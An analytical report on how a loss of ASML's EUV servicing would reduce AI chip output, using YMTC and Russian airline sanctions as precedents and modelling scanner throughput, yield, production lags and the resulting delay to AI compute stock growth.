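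In November 2026 Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, made a much more optimistic forecast for the Chinese fabs at an event held by the news company Semafor, where he spoke alongside Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reports that Fouquet said somebody working under another brand would take over immediately if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China. He said this had already happened to other equipment makers, and that the fabs using their machines were still running normally. He did not name the makers or give any output figures.

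Fouquet was talking about DUV scanners, since China has no EUV scanners for ASML to service. 驱动之家's report on the event, *ASML总裁急了* (2026), states that Nikon, Canon and Chinese companies can all repair DUV scanners, and some can build them. No other company makes EUV scanners, so no rival manufacturer could take over their repair.

Fouquet also had a strong reason to play down the effect of a service ban, because ASML is lobbying against the MATCH Act. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025 (快科技, *ASML CEO当众泼冷水*, 2026), and the company expects about 20% in 2026 (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). He argued that under a ban ASML would lose its knowledge of how the machines were running and its control over them, but the fabs would not stop.

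Five months earlier ASML had told US officials that EUV scanners need constant upkeep from its employees. Both statements suited the company when it made them, but both could be true, because EUV scanners, unlike DUV scanners, have a light source that wears out in months. Fouquet's remark about DUV would then be weak evidence about EUV.

### Chinese fabs after October 2022

Fouquet probably meant American equipment makers. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Han and Ke report in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA began withdrawing engineers on 12 October.

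The best-documented case is Yangtze Memory Technologies, or YMTC, which makes NAND flash, the memory used for storage. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, based on a Wall Street Journal story, reported that KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff from YMTC and paused upgrades to its machines. This loss was serious because modern NAND stacks memory cells in more than a hundred layers, and making it depends heavily on etching and deposition, the specialities of Lam and Applied Materials.

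A person who spoke to Bloomberg that month predicted that YMTC could keep some production lines going on stockpiled components (Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*). That prediction was more accurate than the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, which continued "No More 3D NAND".

National output figures for that month are weak evidence of the withdrawal's effect. Chinese output fell to 22.5 billion chips in October 2022, the steepest drop in records going back to 1997, according to the South China Morning Post. That was fewer than the 25.9 billion made in April, when lockdowns disrupted factories in Shanghai. But demand was weak, and output had already fallen by 24.7% in August, before the new rules. Wafers also take months to pass through a fab, so most of October's chips were already well into production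 when the engineers left in the middle of the month.

YMTC did suffer under the US controls. Cao and Pan reported in *Top Chinese memory chip maker YMTC said to be laying off* that the company was laying off up to 10% of its workforce less than two months after the US government put it on a trade blacklist. The research firm Yole estimated that the controls had effectively capped YMTC's growth at 115,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, eeNews Europe reported. A frozen EUV fleet would also limit expansion first.

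In 2023 YMTC was working with Chinese suppliers to copy parts for its Lam machines, including electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place during etching and deposition. It was also looking for foreign companies outside the United States to maintain its equipment. One person familiar with the work expected that, if this failed, yields would fall gradually for lack of maintenance and parts (South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties with domestic supplier*). State-backed investors had put $7 billion into the company that year, so it could afford to try several solutions at once.

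The effort seems to have worked. By September 2024, Chinese suppliers such as AMEC, Naura and Piotech were handling more of YMTC's main production steps, although YMTC still relied on ASML and Lam for key machines, according to TechNode (2024). In the second quarter of 2026, YMTC had 14% of the world's NAND shipments and passed Japan's Kioxia to take third place for the first time. Its production lines were practically full, according to 황 (2026) in *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*.

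YMTC's recent revenue overstates its recovery. Its parent company took in 47 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, about three times the average quarter of 2025. But YMTC's average selling price was 173% higher than in 2025. Dividing the rise in revenue by the rise in price implies that it sold roughly 9% more memory. That is healthy growth for a company that lost its main suppliers' engineers less than four years earlier.

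YMTC's case shows that an advanced fab can survive the loss of several toolmakers' support. But YMTC has published no monthly wafer counts for 2022 to 2024, so outsiders can't tell how far its output fell before it recovered. Even with those counts, the worldwide memory slump in 2023 would have hidden some of the damage.

### Russian airlines after March 2022

Russian aviation offers better figures. In early March 2022 Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying Russian airlines with parts and technical support, after Western governments imposed sanctions. Those airlines depended on Western jets for most of their traffic. Rosaviatsia, Russia's aviation agency, counts the passengers they carry each year:

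| Year | Passengers | Compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 million | 100% |
| 2022 | 95 million | 86% |
| 2023 | 105 million | 95% |
| 2024 | 112 million | 101% |
| 2025 | about 109 million | 98% |

Passenger numbers fell in 2022 mainly because Western countries closed their airspace to Russian planes and Russia shut airports near Ukraine, rather than because airlines lacked parts. By 2024 Russian airlines were carrying slightly more passengers than before the sanctions. The small fall in 2025 might be the start of a decline caused by lack of maintenance, but repeated airport closures because of drones also cut traffic that year.

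The airlines managed this partly by stripping parked aircraft for parts, which Aeroflot was doing by the summer of 2022. They also got parts through intermediaries in other countries. Russia imported at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts between May 2022 and June 2023, according to Russian customs records. Regulators helped by accepting repairs that the manufacturers had not approved.

Jets with the newest engines fared much worse. According to Russian press reports, about half of the roughly 66 Airbus A320neo-family jets in Russian fleets were out of service by late 2024 because airlines could not get their engines overhauled. Older Airbus and Boeing models, whose engines many more workshops understand, kept flying, so a fleet-wide average would have understated the groundings among the newest jets.

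Passenger counts also leave out any loss of safety. Similarly, a count of wafers processed after a cutoff would miss any rise in faulty chips, because a badly maintained scanner could keep exposing wafers while more of the chips on them failed.

### What carries over to EUV

In both cases the machines lasted longer than many people expected. Staff who used them every day knew more about them than outsiders realized, and owners accepted costs and risks they would have refused in normal times. There is no reason to think TSMC's engineers would be less resourceful than YMTC's. TSMC would also have a greater incentive to keep its EUV scanners running, since they print some of the most valuable products in the world.

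Fabs cut off from ASML would probably have fewer other sources of supply than YMTC or Russian airlines had. YMTC could turn to Chinese and Japanese companies that already made similar etching and deposition machines. Russian airlines could buy from a worldwide trade in parts for thousands of nearly identical aircraft. Only a few hundred EUV scanners exist, and ASML reuses most of the parts it takes back, so dealers probably have few to sell.

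If a government cut off only Taiwan, fabs in South Korea, Japan and the United States would still receive parts, and some of those might be smuggled to TSMC. Smuggling would be difficult as long as ASML's engineers handled the parts themselves and monitored the scanners online. If ASML's supply stopped everywhere, no fab would be receiving parts that could be smuggled.

The closest comparison to an EUV scanner is probably the Airbus A320neo. Its airframe lasts for decades, but its engines need regular overhauls that few workshops can do. Similarly, an EUV scanner's stages and mirrors should last for years, but its light source needs new parts within months. Half of the Russian A320neo fleet was idle after about two and a half years, even with smuggled parts. An EUV fleet with no new droplet generators would go idle much faster, however skilled its engineers.

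So neither case supports the claim that EUV output would hold up for years. They do suggest that a large, experienced owner could survive losing ASML's engineers if parts kept arriving, while a small one could be in trouble much sooner. Running out of parts would be a harder problem for both kinds of owner.

### Rehired engineers and copied parts

If ASML had to withdraw, fabs could replace its field engineers most quickly by hiring those same engineers. Many of the ones in Taiwan and South Korea are local. In a blockade, they might stay in their jobs. Under government controls, they might face prosecution, or at least a lawsuit from ASML over confidential information.

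China has shown that large payments can attract such people. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a recruitment drive that began in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The recruits included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, joined a Shanghai institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

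One former ASML engineer could not replace a whole support organisation. ASML told Reuters that only selected employees have access to its EUV knowledge. An engineer who has spent ten years on wafer stages may know little about droplet generators. A fab would need to hire engineers for all the main modules, and it would still lack the suppliers' specialists, such as those at TRUMPF.

Copying parts takes longer. Around 100 recent graduates in the Shenzhen project take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV scanners. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn bonuses when they succeed. This is good training for both repairing and copying parts, but it teaches them how the pieces fit together, not how to make the alloy, coating or glass. A fab could probably get brackets, cables, pumps and many circuit boards made locally within months, but droplet nozzles and collectors would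 be far harder.

Optics have held China back even in DUV, which it has worked on for much longer than EUV. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, helped develop the first advanced Chinese DUV scanner, which SMIC and Huawei are testing. The Financial Times found that the scanner uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). China began producing its own immersion DUV scanners in 2026, according to Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. The target is only five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML (James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

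### China's EUV prototype

The Shenzhen project's main product is a prototype EUV scanner. According to Reuters, the team completed it in early 2025, six years after China began its wider push for chip self-sufficiency. It is far bigger than ASML's machines and fills nearly a whole factory floor. The engineers used parts from older ASML machines, second-hand components bought through intermediaries, and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. By December 2025 the prototype was producing EUV light but had made no working chips, largely because the team couldn't get optics as good as Zeiss's.

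The Chinese government wanted working chips from the country's EUV machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026 James reported that the machine still had not made any. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged in October that China still relied on DUV while researchers worked on EUV. The Economist reported in July that most industry experts think a fully functional Chinese machine could be a decade away, though they concede that the work is going faster than they expected.

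In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled a separate EUV light source and said that 90% of its components are Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source delivers 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's current sources exceed 500 watts. If a scanner with a 250-watt source processed 160 wafers an hour and spent half its time on exposure, switching to a 15-watt source would cut its output to about 18 wafers an hour, assuming the new source could be fitted at all.

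Li also mentions the problem of long-term stability, which matters as much as power to a fab that needs a replacement source. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless (Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). He says China announced a DUV scanner some years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

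No fab cut off in the next few years could count on Chinese scanners or light sources to replace ASML's, but the people who built the Chinese machines could be useful sooner. If China captured TSMC's fabs with the scanners intact, it could send in former ASML engineers and a team with years of practice taking ASML's components apart. They would probably get more use out of the scanners than most forecasters expect from a captured fab, provided they could find enough tin-source parts to keep the light sources running.

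## From fewer exposures to fewer AI chips

Dull collectors, failed droplet generators and slow repairs reduce the number of EUV passes a fab can make. The resulting loss of AI chips depends on how many passes each chip needs, which products the fab drops first, and how many of the finished chips work.

### Scanners per gigawatt

AI companies often measure chip orders in gigawatts, the power that the chips and their servers will draw. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Dylan Patel estimated how many EUV scanners it takes to make a gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production.

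On this estimate, a gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of which use EUV, so the 3-nanometre wafers need 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes. Patel estimates that all the wafers together need about 2 million, enough to occupy three and a half scanners for a year.

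Patel gives no layer counts for the other wafers, but the total looks right. TSMC's 5-nanometre process has up to 14 EUV layers, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*, so 6,000 wafers need at most 84,000 passes. That leaves about 816,000 for the memory, or 4.8 per wafer, close to the five or so that SemiWiki counted on DRAM.

The figure of 20 layers at 3 nanometres also looks right. *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023) gives up to 25 layers for TSMC's first 3-nanometre process and up to 19 for N3E, a cheaper version. Rubin uses N3P, a slight shrink of N3E. But Shilov's layer counts come partly from SemiAnalysis, so this isn't an independent check.

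The wafer count is harder to test. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, calculate that about 109,000 wafers would make 0.7 million Rubin processors, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers make about 350,000 processors, and each accounts for 2.8 kilowatts of the gigawatt. That is plausible, since current racks of 72 processors draw 120 to 140 kilowatts, a little under 2 kilowatts per processor, and Rubin needs more. But Chiam, Xie and Wang also work for SemiAnalysis, so the agreement shows only that the firm's numbers are consistent with each other.

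The scanner's speed is the least certain input. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour for 90% of the time. Dividing 2 million passes by 3.5 scanners gives about 571,000 passes per scanner a year, or 65 an hour round the clock. Patel's 75 is a third of the NXE:3800E's rated speed and less than half of the NXE:3600D's. Higher doses and idle time could explain much of the gap, but Patel doesn't say how much each contributes.

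The table shows how many scanners a gigawatt would need at other speeds. The 2022 average and the best week come from the ASML figures given earlier.

| Basis | Passes per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Average scanner in 2022 | 340,000 | 5.9 |
| Patel's estimate | 571,000 | 3.5 |
| Best week of any scanner by mid-2023, sustained all year | 1.06 million | 1.9 |
| NXE:3800E at 230 wafers an hour, 90% available and never idle | 1.81 million | 1.1 |

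Patel's figure is believable as an average for today's mixed fleet, but the true number could be from about two to five. It also falls as scanners improve, which Patel ignores for simplicity. ASML expected customers to add 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with about the same number of new machines, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) reports that the company also upgraded many NXE:3800E scanners already in fabs to 220 wafers an hour in the first half of 2025. Forecasters should therefore count passes rather than scanners where they can.

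An error in the figure of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt would have less effect on estimates of percentage losses. If a fab makes one product and loses 20% of its passes, it loses about 20% of its wafers, regardless of how many scanners a gigawatt requires.

At Patel's rate, a fab loses about 100,000 Rubin processors, or 0.29 gigawatts of data centre capacity, for each scanner that stands idle for a year. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centre costs around $50 billion, so each scanner supports about $14 billion of construction a year, and a fab would try hard to keep it printing AI chips.

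Patel thinks clean-room space, rather than scanners, will limit chipmakers until about 2028, so some fabs may have spare scanner time at first. TSMC probably has little spare scanner time at 3 nanometres, where Chiam and colleagues expect its lines to run above 100% of nominal capacity in late 2026.

### Which chips a fab would give up first

AI chips share EUV scanners with phone and PC processors, so a fab could protect AI output by making fewer of the others. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output in 2025. They used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor, and over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining the processor and its memory in one package.

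Epoch AI has since revised these figures slightly. Its *Methodology* gives about 10% of advanced logic, 87% of CoWoS and 90% of HBM for 2025. The HBM share rose to 97% in the last quarter.

AI processors used so small a share of logic output in 2025 that AI companies could have kept all of them even if EUV output had halved, provided that fabs prioritized their orders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a softer constraint for this reason. AI companies could outbid phone makers for logic wafers, but there were few other HBM buyers to outbid.

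That cushion is shrinking quickly. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, because they include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers, while Epoch's cover only accelerators, on 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. But the newest accelerators need 3-nanometre wafers, so SemiAnalysis's figures are the better guide to a cutoff in 2027.

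TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, also thinks chips are now the constraint. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that Wei told investors a customer's customer had said TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck for new data centres.

The table shows how much AI chip output would remain if a fab gave AI chips complete priority. If AI chips normally take a share *s* of the wafers and total output falls to a fraction *r* of normal, AI chip output falls to *r* ÷ *s* of normal, or stays at 100% if *r* is larger than *s*.

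| Total output remaining | AI takes 12% of wafers | AI takes 60% | AI takes 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 50% | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| 25% | 100% | 42% | 29% |

If all customers took the same percentage cut, AI output would equal the figure in the first column. The real outcome would probably be in between. Chiam and colleagues say AI customers already get clear priority at TSMC, but Patel expects TSMC to trim Apple's orders rather than drop the company.

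Switching products is fairly easy when both use the same process. The fab loads different masks and starts different wafers, without moving any scanners. A quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers that phones use in 2026 would be enough for the 0.7 million Rubin processors mentioned above, or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. But wafers already started as phone chips can't be switched, so the extra AI chips would take months to appear.

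TSMC already sends wafers to other fabs for certain layers to free up 3-nanometre capacity. After a cutoff, it could do the same to work around broken scanners, because wafers are much easier to move than scanners.

Memory makers would face a harder choice. AI companies already take nearly all the HBM, but HBM is a small part of DRAM production, so a memory maker short of EUV passes could cut ordinary memory first. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026. It uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so it probably takes a little over a fifth of DRAM wafers.

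However, a wafer yields far fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM. If shipments of consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory released would equal nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand in bits, but the same wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand if they were used to make HBM. Memory makers would also need more equipment to stack and test HBM, and they would want higher prices for it because ordinary DRAM is now about as profitable as HBM.

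CoWoS packaging doesn't need EUV, so a cutoff would leave packaging lines short of chips. In late 2024 and early 2025, when packaging was the bottleneck, a small loss of EUV passes might not have reduced accelerator output. Chiam and colleagues say the bottleneck has since eased.

If TSMC lost a fab, it would have much less room to protect AI chips by making fewer phone chips. It makes most of its 3-nanometre wafers at one site, Fab 18 in southern Taiwan, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026). Destroying that site would stop production of both phone and AI wafers there. Patel guesses that losing all of Taiwan would leave Intel and Samsung making 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year by the end of the decade, instead of hundreds. Losing Taiwan might also partly cut off ASML's supplies to fabs elsewhere, because its scanners contain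 many Taiwanese chips, though not the most advanced ones.

### Getting more chips from each pass

A fab could favour chips with fewer EUV layers, but going back from 3 to 5 nanometres would gain little. A 5-nanometre wafer takes up to 14 passes, compared with 19 for N3E, a 3-nanometre process. But by Shilov's figures, N3E fits 1.6 times as many logic transistors into the same area, so it delivers about 18% more of them per pass. On-chip memory cells are the same size in both processes, so a chip with a lot of memory might do better at 5 nanometres.

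Replacing TSMC's first 3-nanometre process with N3E would save more. It cuts the number of EUV layers by about a quarter and lowers logic density by only 6%. However, most customers chose the cheaper N3E from the start, so there may be little production left to convert.

DUV scanners could take over some EUV layers. TSMC's second 7-nanometre process used EUV for up to four layers to reduce multiple exposures with DUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. A fab could return those layers to DUV at 7 nanometres, but the patterns at 3 nanometres are finer, and DUV may not print some of them at an acceptable yield.

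If a fab could move four of the 20 EUV layers on a 3-nanometre wafer to DUV, it would need 20% fewer EUV passes. At 7 nanometres, DUV needs almost four steps to replace each EUV step. At that ratio, moving four layers would add about 15 exposures to the 50 or so that DUV scanners already make on each wafer. The fab would need about 30% more DUV capacity, along with new masks, more etching and months of qualification.

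DRAM is a better candidate for production without EUV because it has few EUV layers and older generations had none. In Patel's estimate, memory accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of AI chips. If memory makers gave up EUV entirely, a gigawatt would need about two scanners instead of three and a half. This would help Samsung's and SK hynix's memory lines but not TSMC's processors. Memory makers' longer-term plan is 3D DRAM, which gets far more bits from each EUV pass, but Patel doesn't expect it until the end of the decade or later.

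Chip designers could also go back to 7 nanometres and avoid EUV altogether. Patel thinks the industry might do this if it became desperate enough for computing power. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 5,000 trillion for Rubin.

Much of that gap comes from better design rather than smaller transistors. On some AI models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips run about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, although both use versions of the same process. A new 7-nanometre chip could use some of those design improvements. But each chip would have less computing power, so a model would have to run on more of them, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. Designing the chip would also take more than a year, so it would not help in the first year of a cutoff.

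All these workarounds would fail if the fab were destroyed. Those that rely on DUV could also fail if a government restricted the servicing of DUV scanners.

### Yield would fall before scanners stopped

A neglected scanner can keep running but print worse chips, a loss that counting EUV passes would miss. It may place a layer slightly out of line with the one beneath, or hold the wafer slightly out of focus, which blurs the lines.

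The margins are small. Patel puts the tolerance for overlay, the alignment between layers, at around 3 nanometres. ASML's specification for the NXE:3600D is 1.7 nanometres on real products, Maas and colleagues report, and patterns from two different scanners should match to within 1.1 nanometres. Suppose that poor calibration doubled the mismatch between scanners to 2.2 nanometres. If the sources of error are independent, the total error becomes

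√(1.7² − 1.1² + 2.2²) = 2.6 nanometres

which uses up most of the tolerance. Newer scanners match more closely, with a limit of 0.9 nanometres for the NXE:3800E compared with 1.5 for the NXE:3400C. An old scanner therefore can't always stand in for a broken new one.

Fabs can limit the damage. They measure overlay on samples of finished layers and use the results to correct the scanner, which TSMC can do without ASML. They can also print the most demanding layers of a wafer on the same scanner so that its errors cancel out, although the wafer may have to wait for that machine. If a fab catches a bad exposure before etching, it can strip the resist and print the layer again, which saves the wafer but uses another EUV exposure. There is no public figure for how fast an EUV scanner drifts without ASML's calibration.

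Large chips suffer most from random defects. A common approximation is

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

AI processors are often close to the largest size a scanner can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres. The table compares an AI die of 8 square centimetres with a phone chip of 1 square centimetre. It assumes that 60% of the AI dies normally work, which is within the 50% to 85% range that Epoch AI gives for advanced processes.

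| Defect density | Working AI dies | Working phone chips |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 94% |
| 1.5 times normal | 46% | 91% |
| Twice normal | 36% | 88% |

Doubling the defect density cuts the number of working AI dies by 40%, but the number of working phone chips by only 6%. A fab that lost 20% of its passes and had 1.5 times the normal defect density would make 38% fewer working AI dies.

The formula probably exaggerates the difference. Designers include spare circuits in AI chips and sell many dies with a few faulty parts switched off. Poor alignment also tends to spoil a whole region of the wafer, which ruins the chips there whether they are phone chips or AI chips.

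Some bad dies would pass their first test and then fail in the finished package, which would also waste the HBM attached to them. HBM made up 60% of what the four big designers spent on chip components in 2025, so fabs would have to test dies more strictly as quality fell.

A worldwide cutoff would lower yields at every fab, whereas destroying one fab leaves yields at the others normal. Fabs could do little to predict how far yields would fall.

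### The months between a lost pass and a missing chip

Accelerators take roughly five to seven months to make, so sales would hold up for a while even if scanners began failing immediately. A wafer spends three or four months in the fab. Epoch AI assumes that the finished accelerator ships about 10 weeks later, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more.

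A missed EUV pass would reduce accelerator output somewhat sooner. Most EUV layers are in the transistors and the finest wiring, which the fab prints before the coarser wiring above. If the last EUV pass comes about two thirds of the way through fabrication, accelerator output would fall three and a half to six months after a missed pass.

Stocks of finished chips would add a little time. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at manufacturing cost. Epoch attributes 70% to 80% of that to AI processors, equal to almost four months of Nvidia's spending on components at the time. But much of this inventory was chips still in production or memory waiting for processors, so it overlaps with the delay above. Excluding the roughly 700,000 older H200 chips that Nvidia was apparently holding for China, the finished AI processors come to about one month's worth.

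Losing the fabs themselves would reduce chip supply sooner and by more than losing ASML's support, because the wafers in process would also be destroyed. TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode, so its fabs hold perhaps 480,000 to 700,000 unfinished ones. If 60% of those are for AI, that share represents five to eight gigawatts of Rubin chips. Accelerators made from wafers that had already left the fabs would keep shipping for about 10 weeks after the loss, if the packaging plants survived.

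Even a remote shut-off of every EUV scanner would do less immediate damage than destroying the fabs, because about a third of the unfinished wafers would already have had their last EUV pass and the fabs could finish them on their other machines. At 3 nanometres, that would save roughly two gigawatts of chips.

In a slower decline, a fab could save most of the remaining unfinished wafers. The average unfinished wafer has already had more than half of its EUV passes, so completing it takes less than half as many passes as making a new one. If engineers expected the scanners to fail within weeks, they should start no new wafers and use the remaining passes on the wafers nearest completion. Otherwise the fab could end up with hundreds of thousands of partly printed wafers it couldn't finish.

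## How to put the lag into compute projections

Forecasts of AI progress usually depend on the compute stock, the total computing power of all existing AI chips. A cutoff slows the growth of that stock but doesn't remove chips already running in data centres. To estimate how long a cutoff would delay AI, a forecaster therefore needs to know how large the stock is, how fast it would have grown without the cutoff, and how quickly chip output would fall.

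### What the published models leave out

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) alongside AI 2027, its scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean expected the stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024.) Each year, chips would deliver 1.35 times as much computing power for their size, and chipmakers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area.

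Dean looked at three possible bottlenecks (wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory) but did not model an interruption to any of them. The forecast treated wafers as plentiful. It put AI's share of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2027 at no more than about 40%, so if AI got priority, TSMC could lose half its advanced wafers that year and still make every AI processor in the forecast. That assumption is out of date. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reports that AI companies' leaders now consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the limit on their plans. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* runs to 2031 but draws heavily on Dean's, so it also assumes uninterrupted supply.

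AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as automating all of a company's coding. It lets compute growth slow gradually as chip production, investment and energy run into limits, but it has no term for a sudden loss of supply.

The AI Futures Project has since clarified, in its update for the second quarter of 2026, that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a cutoff is outside what the group is trying to predict. But the updated model is more useful for studying a cutoff, because it now simulates the leading company's training run and can test the effect of reducing that company's compute. The compute inputs dated from December 2025, and one of the forecasters thought they were already too low.

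Epoch AI's projections have no interruption term either. *GATE* (2025) simulates how compute, automation and investment affect one another across the whole economy, so a user would have to add a cutoff by hand. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown because bigger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns before paying for the next one. Epoch AI has also made median, conservative and aggressive projections of the number of large AI models up to 2030. The conservative projection has slower growth throughout, rather than normal growth followed by an abrupt stop.

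*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that forecasters can reasonably leave out such shocks if they say so, but asks them to estimate how likely the shocks are. It cites a prediction market that gave a 22% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, although it calls the first figure a bit high. An invasion could destroy the fabs, cut them off or do both, so neither figure is the probability of a cutoff.

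### Equations for output and stock

The formula for EUV passes needs two more terms to give the computing power of new AI chips:

chip output = scanners × availability × throughput × yield × computing power per pass

Yield here means the share of chips that work, relative to normal. Computing power per pass is an average over everything the fab prints, so it rises when designers improve their chips or when the fab uses more of its wafers for AI chips. Patel's figures imply that each pass used to make Nvidia's Rubin provides a little under one H100-equivalent.

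A modeller can express each term as a fraction of its value on the day of the cutoff. Losses in several terms multiply, so tracking only the number of working scanners could miss much of the decline.

The stock is what remains in use of everything made so far:

compute stock = starting stock + output since the cutoff − chips retired

After a cutoff, output goes through three phases:

1. **Growth stops.** The fab gets no new scanners or upgrades.
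2. **Buffers hold.** Spare parts, idle scanner time and the fab's own engineers keep output level.
3. **Output declines.** Worn light sources, failed parts and poor calibration reduce availability, throughput and yield.

Two numbers describe the last two phases, the length of the buffer *b* and the time *h* that output then takes to halve. With output at the start set to 1,

output = 1 until time *b*, and 0.5^((t − b) ÷ h) after that

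Time in the equation should start when chip deliveries stop growing, some months after the cutoff, because wafers already in the fab have to be finished. The equation also slightly underestimates compute, because it ignores the half-installed scanners that ASML's engineers might stay to finish.

### Three cases over two years

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The example assumes that 2.5-fold growth would continue without an interruption. All quantities are in units of current yearly output, meaning what the industry would make in a year at today's rate.

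The starting stock follows from the growth rate. If output has always grown 2.5-fold a year, all past output adds up to

1 ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.09

Growth was faster in 2023, so less of the real stock is old. If output grew sixfold a year until the end of 2023 and 2.5-fold a year for the next three years, the starting stock is 1.06, which makes little difference. One unit is more than the past twelve months' production, which is only 0.65 units because output is rising so fast. The stock is 1.67 times that twelve-month production. Dean's figures for 2026 give nearly the same ratio, with a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents and production of 25 million.

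Without a cutoff, the stock after *t* years is 1.09 × 2.5ᵗ, or 6.82 after two years. The three cases are:

- **Case A, erosion:** output stays flat for six months, then halves every year.
- **Case B, flat:** output stays at today's level throughout.
- **Case C, sudden loss:** 90% of output disappears on the first day and doesn't come back.

In the erosion case, the first six months add 0.5 to the stock. The next eighteen add

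(1 − 0.5^1.5) ÷ ln 2 = 0.93

so the stock reaches 1.09 + 0.5 + 0.93 = 2.52. Flat output adds 2 units in two years, and a sudden loss leaves only 0.2.

The delay is how far the stock has fallen behind schedule. If the stock after two years is what it would have been after one year without the cutoff, the delay is one year. In general,

delay in years = ln(uninterrupted stock ÷ actual stock) ÷ ln 2.5

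For erosion after two years, that is ln(6.82 ÷ 2.52) ÷ 0.916, or about 1.1 years.

| Case | Stock after two years | Share of uninterrupted path | Delay after one year | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | 6.82 | 100% | none | none |
| A, erosion | 2.52 | 37% | 4 months | 1.1 years |
| B, flat | 3.09 | 45% | 3.5 months | 0.9 years |
| C, sudden loss | 1.29 | 19% | 11 months | 1.8 years |

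The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) provides a starting point for rough absolute estimates. If the January 2026 stock of 15 million H100 equivalents grew 2.5-fold during the year, it would be about 37 million at the start of 2027. By the start of 2029, it would be about 234 million without a cutoff, 106 million with flat output, 87 million with erosion and 44 million after a sudden loss.

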